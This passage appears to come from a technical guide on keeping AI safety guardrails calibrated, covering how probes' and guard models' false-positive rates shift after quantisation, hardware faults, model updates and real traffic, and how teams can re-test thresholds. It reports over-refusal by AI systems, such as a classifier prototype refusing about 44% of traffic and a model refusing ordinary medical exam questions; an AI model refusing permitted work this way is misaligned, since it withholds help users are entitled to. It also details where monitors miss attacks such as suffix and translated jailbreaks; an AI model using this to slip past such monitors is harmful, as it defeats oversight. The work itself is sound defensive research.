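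Kadadekar measured whether the main model refuses, not whether a guardrail flags content. But a guard model is also a language model, and there is no obvious reason why quantisation couldn't change its verdicts too. His results show at least that a quality benchmark can't replace a direct safety test after quantisation.

He also compared the direction in the model's activations associated with refusal before and after quantisation. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 in every quantised version he checked, including those whose refusals had collapsed. This similarity doesn't guarantee that a probe reading such a direction will still work, because quantisation could add the same amount to every benign score without rotating the direction, which would change the FPR at T.

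The closest evidence on a frozen threshold comes from an anonymous 2026 submission on compressed models, which Shire and Kim discuss. After pruning removed two of every four weights, a probe's flag rate at a frozen threshold fell. Correcting for the change in the model's average activations recovered most of the lost detections at the main layers tested, which suggests a systematic shift rather than random noise. This result is for pruning, and although Duan's benchmark of probes covers quantisation and fine-tuning, it gives no false positive rate at a frozen threshold.

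Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, ran the same images through 32-bit and 8-bit versions of four classifiers that label breast lesions as malignant or benign. For one of them, a vision transformer, AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.732. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malignant cases found with the share of "malignant" labels that are correct, fell from 61 to 24. The ranking of the images worsened much less than the decisions, as one would expect if the scores had moved relative to the cutoff. The 8-bit F1 score varied widely over three training runs, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

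They also compared the two versions' outputs image by image, as a parity test would. For one classifier, ResNet-50, the 8-bit version was right on only 30% of the images where the two versions' outputs differed sharply, compared with 71% of the rest. But the number of sharp disagreements was a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model lost. ResNet-50 had 123 in 1,152 predictions and lost 6.5 percentage points, while a wider variant of the same network had 211 and lost one point.

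Salem and colleagues handled quantisation by choosing a new threshold at each precision. Across 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of three models, the average error rate among answered questions never exceeded 7%, within the budget of 10%. The models answered fewer questions as a result. For example, the 4-bit version of Gemma answered 6% of the questions, compared with 29% at 16 bits. Because they reset the threshold each time, the experiment doesn't show how badly the 16-bit threshold would have done on the 4-bit model. They still advise against reusing a threshold at another precision, because the scores shift.

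The first run also wrongly suggested a problem specific to 8-bit arithmetic. Over 50 random splits of the data, the 8-bit version of Llama exceeded the error budget in 24% of cases, against 8% for the 16-bit version. Over 500 splits, the rates were 11% and 9%.

### Faults on one kind of hardware

A machine can also compute wrong results. Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's accelerators and Google's TPUs. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One of them, on the TPU servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the reply. This fault affected some models for four days and another for more than a week. It did not affect customers who used the same models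 through other companies' platforms.

A second fault, in the compiler that prepares programs for TPUs, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The third was a routing error that, according to InfoQ (2025), affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.

Anthropic's account is about the quality of answers and includes no measurements of guardrails. But the first fault corrupted token probabilities, and a guard model's score is often a token probability, so a similar fault could change the score. A probe would be unaffected by an error that occurs only when the model picks its next token, because the probe reads activations computed earlier.

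Faults of this kind are hard to see in overall figures because most machines work properly. In the last row of the table above, 5% of requests score one standard deviation too high. The overall FPR is 1.4%, but if those requests all go to one group of faulty servers, the FPR on those servers is 9.2%. A parity test on a single production machine would most likely miss the faulty servers, which is why it helps to log the machine type with every score and compare results by type. Anthropic had trouble tracing its faults partly because each one caused different symptoms on different platforms, at different rates. It has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. For a guardrail, a team could send a fixed set of stored prompts to every type of machine at each deployment and check that the scores still agree.

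## Re-measuring the error rates after the model changes

A new version of the backbone has different weights, so every score can change. Changing only the chip hardly affected the FPR at a fixed threshold, but Shire and Kim found that changing the model could multiply it by 15.

### Sixteen updates with the threshold fixed

Shire and Kim's guardrails are linear probes, which multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results. They trained each probe on the old model's activations and set the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. They then ran the same prompts through the new model without changing the probe's weights, layer or threshold. They tested 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters, using two datasets for two of the updates, for a total of 18 cases.

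The study had two phases. The first covered seven model updates. Six replaced a base model, which has learned only to continue text, with the chat model its developer made from it, and the seventh replaced the base model Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. The second phase covered four new releases of chat models and five steps in the further training of two models, OLMo-2 and Tulu 3.

In the first phase, the FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine cases. In the second, it at least doubled in two of the nine and fell by more than half in one. The table shows eight of the 18 cases.

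| Update | Phase | New FPR ÷ old FPR | TPR before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 1 | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 1 | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 1 | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1 | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
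| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 2 | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both chat | 2 | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 2 | 1.2 | 73.2%, 74.1% | 0.978, 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the worst case, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, a factor of about 15. The table lists 17.4 because that figure is the ratio averaged over 1,000 reshuffles of the benign prompts. A service with a million benign requests a day would have about 151,000 false alarms a day instead of about 10,000. AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in this case and changed by no more than that in the others.

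The TPR rose in all ten cases of over-flagging. A team that tested the new model only on harmful prompts would have seen detection improve and might have approved the update.

With the Mistral chat release, the guardrail instead flagged too few prompts. The FPR fell to about an eighteenth of its old value, but the TPR halved, so the guardrail missed nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts. The release also changed two settings that control how the model handles word positions and long inputs, so the new weights may not be the only cause. This was the only case of under-flagging among the 18, which is too few to show how common the problem is.

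Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made little difference, as the FPR still at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase cases. The choice of layer mattered more. In an extra test outside the 18 cases, updating Mistral's base model from v0.1 to v0.2 barely changed the FPR at the layer the researchers had selected but nearly tripled it at another. A team therefore has to test the layer its probe reads.

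### Which updates move the threshold most

The two phases differed in several ways at once, so they don't establish that updates to chat models are fairly safe. Even the chat models read the bare prompt in the first phase, but in the second they read prompts in their own chat templates. The phases also used different mixes of data. Shire and Kim chose the second-phase updates by a rule fixed in advance, but no written rule explains the first-phase selection.

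Three second-phase updates also changed the text that reached the model, for example by adding a system instruction. Both second-phase cases of over-flagging were among these three. When the researchers repeated the test with probes that read only the last token of the templated prompt, both cases of over-flagging disappeared. One FPR was close to its old value, and the other had more than halved. These probes also used newly selected layers, so the reading position may not fully explain the change. The direction of the error can evidently depend on both the update and how the probe reads the model.

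*The base case*, an anonymous paper made public in October 2026 that Shire and Kim discuss, provides better evidence on how the kind of update matters. It follows probes through the training stages of two models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with thresholds set for a 5% FPR. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones, but the FPR at the fixed threshold drifted. It drifted more after updates to the base model than after updates to a model that had already had further training. The OLMo-2 results in the second phase fit this pattern. The FPR rose almost sixfold at the first step away from the base model, and by about 5% of its value at each of the next two. Even so, the Mistral release shows that replacing one chat model with another can disable much of a guardrail.

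What the update teaches the model also matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Their three datasets were Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain examples meant to teach a model to avoid harm.

After 25 training steps on Alpaca, the FPR was off target by a factor of 1.6, averaged over the layers. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average factor was about 10, and at the worst layer the FPR was 21 times its target. After 100 steps, the average factors fell to 1.4 for Alpaca and 4.6 for PKU-SafeRLHF. Even a short fine-tune therefore needs re-validation, since the errors were larger after 25 steps than after 100.

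HH-harmless gave similar results, but some of its training conversations contained prompts from the test set. PKU-SafeRLHF had no such overlap by the same count, so its comparison with Alpaca is cleaner. The researchers trained only one model for each dataset, so they don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

A possible explanation is that safety training moves the activations of benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. The average shift after the safety fine-tunes aligned with the probe's direction roughly three to five times as closely as a random direction would. Shire and Kim offer this explanation as an interpretation, not a demonstrated cause. Whatever the cause, an update intended to make a model safer can make its guardrail flag many more harmless requests.

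### What an AUROC test can detect

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran a much larger benchmark but measured AUROC rather than the FPR at a fixed threshold. The benchmark covers two chat models and four types of probe, which detect harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations and requests a model should refuse. Combining these with 12 kinds of update, six layers and five training runs gave 2,520 usable cases.

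A case counts only if the probe's AUROC was at least 0.75 before the update. The probe is stale if its AUROC then falls by 0.05 or more, or ends below 0.70.

| Kind of update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA merged into the model's weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
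| QLoRA (LoRA on a 4-bit model) | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Fine-tuning damaged many probes, while quantisation alone damaged very few. The damage also depended on the task, with AUROC falling by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal data but only 8% for requests that should be refused. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) also reports that ordinary probes lost several points of AUROC after LoRA fine-tuning. Probes lost less when they used a prompt's similarity to a fixed set of example prompts instead of using the activations directly.

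None of Shire and Kim's 18 cases is stale by Duan's criteria. The largest change in AUROC was about a ninth of the 0.05 limit, and the lowest AUROC after an update was 0.911. The criteria measure only how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above benign ones.

For the same reason, Duan's result for quantisation does not show that an old threshold is safe to keep on a quantised model. The median change in AUROC was at most 0.006, but the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B tripled the FPR while changing AUROC by only 0.0002. Duan also recorded the TPR at a 1% FPR, which fell by a median of 10 percentage points for the harmfulness probes. That measure uses whatever threshold gives a 1% FPR on the updated model, so it doesn't show the FPR at the old T either.

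The two studies found different effects of fine-tuning on AUROC. In Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs, the median fall was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's figure. Shire and Kim used different models, data and tasks from Duan, and can't say which difference matters. Duan found that a probe retrained on the updated model usually recovered about 98% of the lost AUROC. In those cases the information was still in the activations, but the old probe no longer read it correctly.

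Comparing the two models' activations directly is a poor substitute for measuring the FPR. For the Llama update just mentioned, the activations scored at least 0.993 at every layer tested on a standard similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured how far an update rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts. The angles ranged from 17° to 35° and had no clear relation to the change in AUROC.

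### Estimating the new FPR from the mean and spread

Since the damage comes from movement of the benign scores, a natural approach is to describe that movement with a few numbers. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores on the old model, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities on the new one. Shire and Kim's two-moment model takes each old score and moves it to match the new mean and spread:

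$$\tilde s(x) = \mu_1 + \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}\big(s_{\text{old}}(x)-\mu_0\big).$$

The predicted FPR is the share of these adjusted scores at or above T. The researchers registered their predictions for the second phase before scoring it, and tested them at seven layers for each of the nine updates. In 90% of these 63 cases, the predicted change in FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change. When they adjusted only the mean, this fell to 73%. Many of the FPRs had hardly changed, which made them easy to predict. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full method was this accurate in 77% of cases and the mean-only version in 41%, so it is important to account for the change in spread when predicting the FPR.

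The model uses the new scores of the same prompts whose FPR it predicts. It therefore explains a change after the event and cannot forecast one. For practical use, Shire and Kim propose an estimated-rate check, which takes the means and standard deviations from the stored benign prompts and treats the scores as normally distributed:

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

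where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. G estimates the new FPR divided by the old one. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the study, G is the average over five versions of the probe.

Suppose benign scores are normally distributed. Before an update, their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, and T is set at 2.326 for an FPR of 1%. The update raises the mean to 0.4 and the standard deviation to 1.2. T is now (2.326 − 0.4)/1.2 = 1.605 standard deviations above the mean, so the FPR is 5.4%. G is therefore 5.4, and the check raises an alarm. The higher mean alone would have raised the FPR to 2.7%, and the wider spread alone to 2.6%.

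In the earlier example, the harmful scores had a mean of 3. If the update stretches and shifts them in the same way, the TPR rises from 75% to 92% and AUROC stays the same.

The same update does more relative damage to a guardrail with a stricter target:

| Target FPR | T | FPR after the update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 15.0% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 2.326 | 5.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 1.2% | 12 |

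Shire and Kim saw this pattern too. The FPR at least doubled in only five of the 18 cases with a 5% target, compared with ten with a 1% target. But the 5% target did worse in a stricter test, which an update passed only if the FPR's distance from its target did not exceed the error already present before the update. Five of the seven first-phase updates passed at 1%, but only one passed at 5%. A team should therefore re-validate at the target rate it uses.

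### How the checks compare

Shire and Kim compared four ways to detect a damaging update without labelling new prompts. They used the first-phase updates at many layers, 156 cases in all, and called a case damaged if its FPR rose or fell by at least a factor of two. About two thirds were damaged.

| Check | What it needs | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule based on Duan's criteria | Stored benign and harmful prompts | 1.9% | 100% |
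| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Old and new benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Estimated-rate check | Old and new benign scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting flags at T before and after | Old and new benign scores | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores. It can detect a change anywhere in the distribution, including the middle, where few scores are close to T. Suppose every benign score rises by 0.2 standard deviations. The FPR rises from 1% to 1.7%, too little to count as damage. But the largest gap between the distributions is about 0.08, and with 1,000 prompts in each sample, any gap above roughly 0.06 is significant at the 5% level. A team using this test would investigate many updates whose effect on the FPR was tolerable.

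Counting is the most direct method, but it also gave some wrong results. At a 1% target, 1,000 stored prompts produce only about ten flags before the update. The researchers judged each case on separate benign prompts, so some disagreement between the two sets is inevitable when the true ratio is close to 2 or 0.5.

The estimated-rate check uses all the scores instead of only those above T, which helps when the target is low or the sample small, but it depends on the tail of the distribution being roughly normal. It worked less well when Shire and Kim added a constant to every score in the nine first-phase cases. It still flagged 95% of the damaged cases but cleared only 57% of the others. The two-moment model also did worse on these artificial shifts, and all its misses came when the scores moved down. Teams using the check should be more cautious about the estimates it gives of under-flagging.

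A team can run both methods on the same data, using the estimate as an alarm and reporting the FPR from the count, with its exact confidence interval. If the two results clearly disagree, the upper tail of the scores has probably moved differently from the rest, and the team needs more benign prompts to measure it.

### Benign prompts that sound dangerous

The FPR can rise on harder benign prompts even when it looks stable on ordinary ones. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall FPR was only 1.2 times its old value, but the probe raised 2.2 times as many false alarms on the safe prompts of XSTest, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Both measurements used the same threshold and input format.

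Where the overall false positive rate rises sharply, the share of safe XSTest prompts flagged can also rise sharply. At one middle layer, switching from Mistral's base model to its chat model raised that share from 5% to 48%.

Tsatsos found a similar rise with models distilled by training a base model on reasoning written by a stronger one. Probes trained on four base models kept almost the same AUROC on the distilled versions. At their default threshold, however, they flagged 38% to 68% of harmless but alarming prompts on the distilled models, up from 29% to 42% on the base models. The default threshold is a 50% estimated probability of harm. Nobody had set it for a target FPR, so the rates were already high on the base models.

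One reason may be that such probes partly detect alarming language. On these prompts, a simple text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the base-model probes. A benign reference set should therefore include a group of alarming but harmless prompts, with FPR measured separately for that group before and after each update. These prompts shouldn't dominate the set that determines T, because that would push T higher than ordinary traffic requires.

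### Guard models that a vendor retrains

A team that hosts its own backbone can test a new version before switching to it, but a customer of a hosted guard model may find that the model has already changed. OpenAI's moderation service returns a yes-or-no verdict and a score for each of 13 categories of harm. OpenAI's warning about recalibration applies to customers who use their own rules on the scores. Customers who use only the verdict have no T to re-set, but a new model can still change the false-alarm rate on their traffic.

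OpenAI made a large change of this kind in September 2024, when it introduced a moderation model based on GPT-4o. The model could detect additional kinds of harm, and its scores were newly calibrated as probabilities. Either change can alter which requests a customer's existing threshold blocks. For example, if a customer blocks everything that scores above 0.5 and recalibration moves some benign requests from 0.4 to 0.6, the customer starts blocking them.

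Adding categories can raise the FPR without changing any existing score. Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source AI tools, offers an *OpenAI moderation guardrail* that blocks content if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds a threshold (0.5 by default). Suppose there are ten categories, and each one's score exceeds the threshold for a different 0.1% of benign requests. The total FPR is then 1%, and adding two more such categories raises it to 1.2%.

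By default, Mozilla.ai's guardrail calls the model under the name "omni-moderation-latest", so OpenAI can substitute a newer version without any change to the team's code. If the team specifies a dated version instead, T stays paired with the model it was tested on for as long as that version remains available. The team then has time to run its benign and harmful prompts through the old and new versions before switching.

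A vendor's published accuracy figures can't replace this test. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports evaluations from the 26 September 2024 release and warns that they don't cover more recent datasets or models. Its per-category figures include the area under the precision–recall curve, which, like AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold. A customer can measure the FPR at its own T cheaply, since the moderation service is free.

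The customer has no access to the hosted model's activations, but the estimated-rate check needs only scores. Shire and Kim tested it on probe scores, which have no upper or lower limit. Scores between 0 and 1 often bunch near 0 for benign requests, so their mean and standard deviation describe the tail poorly. Converting each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), would remove the limits, but the customer would still have to confirm the result by counting flags.

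Shire and Kim's results don't show how much a guard model typically changes when it is retrained. They left successive versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, out of their main comparison because the releases had also changed the list of harms to detect. If a new version's list adds a kind of content that the old one left out, some prompts in the benign reference set may now count as harmful, and the team has to relabel them before it measures the FPR.

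The error rates of a guardrail that screens answers can also change when only the main model changes. OpenAI notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. If the new model explains its refusals at greater length, the same guard model with the same T may flag more of them. Rescoring stored answers from the old model would miss this, so the team has to send its stored requests to the new model and score the new answers.

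## Testing the threshold on real users' requests

A threshold can miss its target even when the hardware and model are the same as in offline testing. The benign reference set often comes from a curated collection, such as a list of instructions written for training chatbots. Real users paste in whole documents, write in many languages, ask about topics the collection doesn't cover and have long conversations. These differences can raise or lower the FPR.

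The size of the effect depends on how common each kind of request is. If group g makes up a share w_g of benign traffic, then

$$\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{live}} = \sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{FPR}_g.$$

In the earlier example, benign scores were normally distributed and T was 2.326, which gave an FPR of 1%. Suppose the reference set contains no long documents, but 10% of benign live requests are long documents, which score one standard deviation higher on average. The guardrail flags 9.2% of them, so the overall FPR rises to 1.8%, and long documents account for about half of the false alarms. If their share grows to 20%, the FPR rises to 2.6%.

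### From curated instructions to real conversations

Tehabsim and colleagues measured this change for five detectors on four open chat models. The detectors were MTK, a linear probe, GradSafe (which compares a prompt's gradients with those of safe and unsafe examples), HiddenDetect (which reads the model's hidden states) and a simple baseline that flags text with improbable wording. They set each threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real users' requests to a chatbot.

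| FPR on ToxicChat (target 5%) | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Improbable wording | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The FPR exceeded the target in 19 of the 20 combinations, and again in 19 of 20 on WildChat. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that, with only 200 prompts to set each threshold, the measured FPR would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases if chance were the only reason it differed from the target. In the table, 16 of the 20 figures are higher than that.

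To control for sample size, they also set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat. The FPR on ToxicChat was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the excess came from the kind of prompt rather than the number of prompts. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so a few obvious attacks among the "benign" conversations don't explain the excess either.

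This is partly because MTK and the linear probe had other Dolly prompts among their benign examples. Prompts from the same source got low scores, which put T too low for prompts from other sources. A team should therefore avoid setting T on the source that supplied the detector's training data. The overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the wording baseline uses no such examples and still flagged two to three times as many prompts as it should have.

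Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though the match was not exact. For a team with no traffic yet, a public collection of real conversations is probably a better starting point than a list of instructions.

Setting the threshold T on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also reduced detection, much of which had depended on flagging too many prompts. MTK's average true positive rate over 12 categories of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2, and the linear probe's fell from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna.

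The gap between AUROC and TPR was wider for some attack categories than the averages suggest. On Llama-2, the suffix attacks discussed earlier had an AUROC of 0.942 and a TPR of 11.4%. Requests translated into Zulu had an AUROC of 0.902 and a TPR of 3.4%. Excluding the wording baseline, 11 of the 16 detector-model combinations had at least one category with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a TPR below 20%. At a 1% target FPR, none of those 16 averaged a TPR above 41.6%. The Dolly thresholds had made these detectors look much better at catching attacks than they would be at a tolerable FPR.

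### From one test set to another

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran a similar test with a 1% target on detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. Biswas set each threshold on 399 benign standalone prompts, then applied it unchanged to three other benign sets: 778 emails and tables, 398 harmless prompts from a jailbreak collection, and 339 prompts from NotInject, which are harmless but contain words typical of attacks.

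| FPR (target 1%) | Emails and tables | Jailbreak collection | NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 39.7% | 1.3% | 46.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 14.5% | 16.6% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 2.7% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted as a judge | 0.1% | 8.8% | 2.9% |

No single correction factor would fix these thresholds. ProtectAI's detector was close to its target on one set and flagged nearly half of another. Moving from standalone prompts to documents made the three specialised detectors flag too many inputs and the prompted language model flag too few. The language model ranked documents with hidden instructions well above clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.909 for instructions that merely redirect the model's task, but at the old threshold it caught only 19.5% of those.

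The three specialised detectors had very low thresholds, between 0.004 and 0.028, because most benign prompts in the first set scored almost zero. Even an email that scores 0.03 is flagged as an attack. The low thresholds also explain much of the paper's main finding, that the detectors give missed attacks a near-zero probability of being attacks, because an attack is missed only if it scores below the threshold.

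The choice of detector can depend on the test set too. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several types of detector on three test sets they had not used for training or setting thresholds. Fine-tuned language models did best overall, but a simple model based on word frequencies remained competitive on the set that used NotInject for its benign prompts.

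Guardrails that read images and text have the same problem. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) set thresholds for a 5% FPR on the training set of the UnsafeBench benchmark. Averaged over seven models, the FPR was 5.4% to 6.0% on UnsafeBench's test set but 16.2% to 17.4% on another benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, depending on how they computed the score. When they first calibrated the scores as probabilities on UnsafeBench, the FPR on HoliSafe-Bench was still 17.4% or 19.5%.

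The FPR can depend heavily on which dataset a probe and its threshold are moved from and which they are moved to. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, moved probes and their 5% thresholds between two benchmarks of image-and-text requests. The FPR was between 1.7% and 13.6% from VSCBench to MSSBench, and between 55.0% and 79.5% in the other direction. Live traffic may produce less extreme rates, because in both benchmarks a probe can largely predict the label from the image alone, and so may learn features specific to one benchmark.

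Their follow-up distinguishes two possible causes of a high FPR, a misplaced threshold and a probe that can't tell harmful requests from benign ones. Resetting T on benign examples from the new benchmark brought the FPR back to between 4.2% and 5.1%, measured on the same examples used to set T. The average TPR was then only 6.4% to 14.4%, compared with 34.4% to 88.9% for probes trained on the new benchmark. The transferred probes barely ranked harmful requests above benign ones, as their AUROC had dropped to between 0.48 and 0.67. Even the best possible threshold gave a TPR below 15%. A high FPR on live requests is therefore a reason to check AUROC on similar, labelled requests before assuming that a new T will be enough.

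### Long inputs and conversations

Input length is worth testing separately because it changes how a probe combines its token scores. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on short prompts and conversations, and chose the thresholds using only short prompts. Their long test inputs were near Gemini's limit of about a million tokens and consisted of real coding requests, or requests for help with attacks, surrounded by whole code repositories.

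| How the probe combines token scores | FPR, short | FPR, long | TPR, short | TPR, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 86.3% | 0.9% |
| Learned weighted average (attention) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 12.1% |
| Highest token score, 10 sets of learned weights | 0.3% | 7.8% | 84.7% | 99.6% |
| Highest token score, 20 sets of learned weights | 1.1% | 82.1% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 91.4% | 97.0% |

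A short harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes an average score. Taking the maximum avoids this, but each extra token adds another chance of a spurious high score. If each harmless stretch of 1,000 tokens independently has a 0.01% chance of containing a spurious high score, a harmless input of 900,000 tokens has an 8.6% chance of containing at least one.

The test needs long harmful inputs as well as long benign ones. On long inputs, the plain average flagged fewer benign ones but also missed almost all the harmful ones, so it would have passed a test that counted only false alarms.

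The probe in the last row of the table, which the researchers selected for further tests, did well in both columns without training on long inputs. An attention probe trained on long inputs also did well on them, with an FPR of 1.2% and a TPR of 98.7%, but training it cost 22 times as much. Since the long inputs were synthetic, the results show that a threshold can fail on long inputs, but not how often real long documents would set off the probe.

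Multi-turn conversations were also difficult to classify. The selected probe flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, and a linear probe that uses the maximum of a moving average flagged 75.4%. All the percentages are multiples of 1/61, so the test set probably held only 61 conversations. If so, the exact 95% confidence interval for the selected probe is about 5% to 22%. These conversations were designed to resemble attacks, so the probes would flag a smaller share of ordinary chats.

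### What live traffic has shown

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a prototype designed mainly to resist attacks refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version had to meet three limits on false positives at the same time: at most 0.5 percentage points extra on multi-turn WildChat conversations, at most 5% on single WildChat prompts, and at most 5 percentage points extra on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

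They then tested this version on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, the subject the classifiers were meant to guard. The sample came from free and Pro users of the chat service, so it doesn't show the rate for businesses that build their own products on the model.

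Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow mode, on live requests but without blocking any, and it flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The 0.1% WildChat rate mentioned earlier came from versions with different components, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how well a WildChat threshold transfers. The result does show that a very low flag rate on live traffic is achievable. Both production rates also include any harmful requests the classifiers correctly flagged, so false alarms were probably rarer than these rates.

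A guardrail can refuse few requests on average but many from one group of users. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused ordinary exam questions on anatomy and pharmacology, and standard cases of inherited metabolic disease. The refusal rates were well above the average Anthropic had reported, which was under 5% of sessions. The study tested the model from outside and could not determine whether Anthropic's biology and chemistry classifier caused the refusals. It also measured refusals as a share of questions, which isn't directly comparable with a share of sessions. Still, a medical school would learn little from the average about how often its students would be refused.

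### Drawing the sample

A team with live traffic can measure its own rates. One workable procedure is:

1. Draw requests at random from everything that reached the guardrail over at least a full week, including requests it blocked. A log of completed answers leaves out the false alarms. Each record should hold the whole input the guardrail read, with earlier turns and attached documents.
2. Group exact and near duplicates, and keep a count of the copies.
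3. Divide the requests by language, length and customer, and by number of turns if the service is a chatbot. Take enough from each group to measure its FPR.
4. Score the sample on the production stack and count the flags at T.
5. Have people label a random part of the flagged requests and a random part of the rest, without showing them the scores.
6. Report the FPR of each group with its interval, and a total weighted by the groups' real shares of traffic.

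Duplicate requests can distort the test in two ways. A customer's program may send the same template thousands of times, which makes the sample look far larger than it is. Copies can also land in both the set used to choose T and the set used to test it. Zhang and colleagues found that overlap between training and test data can inflate results. When they split MSSBench by the text of the request, 58.5% of the records shared an image across the split, and one probe's TPR was 88.0%. When they kept each image on one side of the split, the probe's TPR was 29.9%.

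However, dropping the copies altogether changes what the team measures. If the guardrail wrongly flags a template that makes up 2% of traffic, the error affects 2% of requests but would count as only one false alarm. The team can score and label one copy and multiply the result by the number of copies, as long as it treats the template as one observation when it calculates the interval.

The weights in the last step matter because the sample deliberately contains too many requests from small groups. Suppose a team tests 2,000 benign requests from each of three groups:

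| Group | Share of benign traffic | Flags in 2,000 | FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, English | 80% | 12 | 0.6% | 0.3%–1.0% |
| Short, other languages | 15% | 40 | 2.0% | 1.4%–2.7% |
| Long documents | 5% | 160 | 8.0% | 6.8%–9.3% |

The weighted FPR is 0.8 × 0.6% + 0.15 × 2.0% + 0.05 × 8.0% = 1.18%. Dividing all 212 flags by 6,000 requests would give 3.5%, about three times the weighted rate. The weighted rate is close to a 1% target, yet about one in twelve users with a long document gets a false alarm. Each group needs the full sample size calculated earlier, so a team can usually measure only a few broad groups and has to accept a less precise estimate for small customers.

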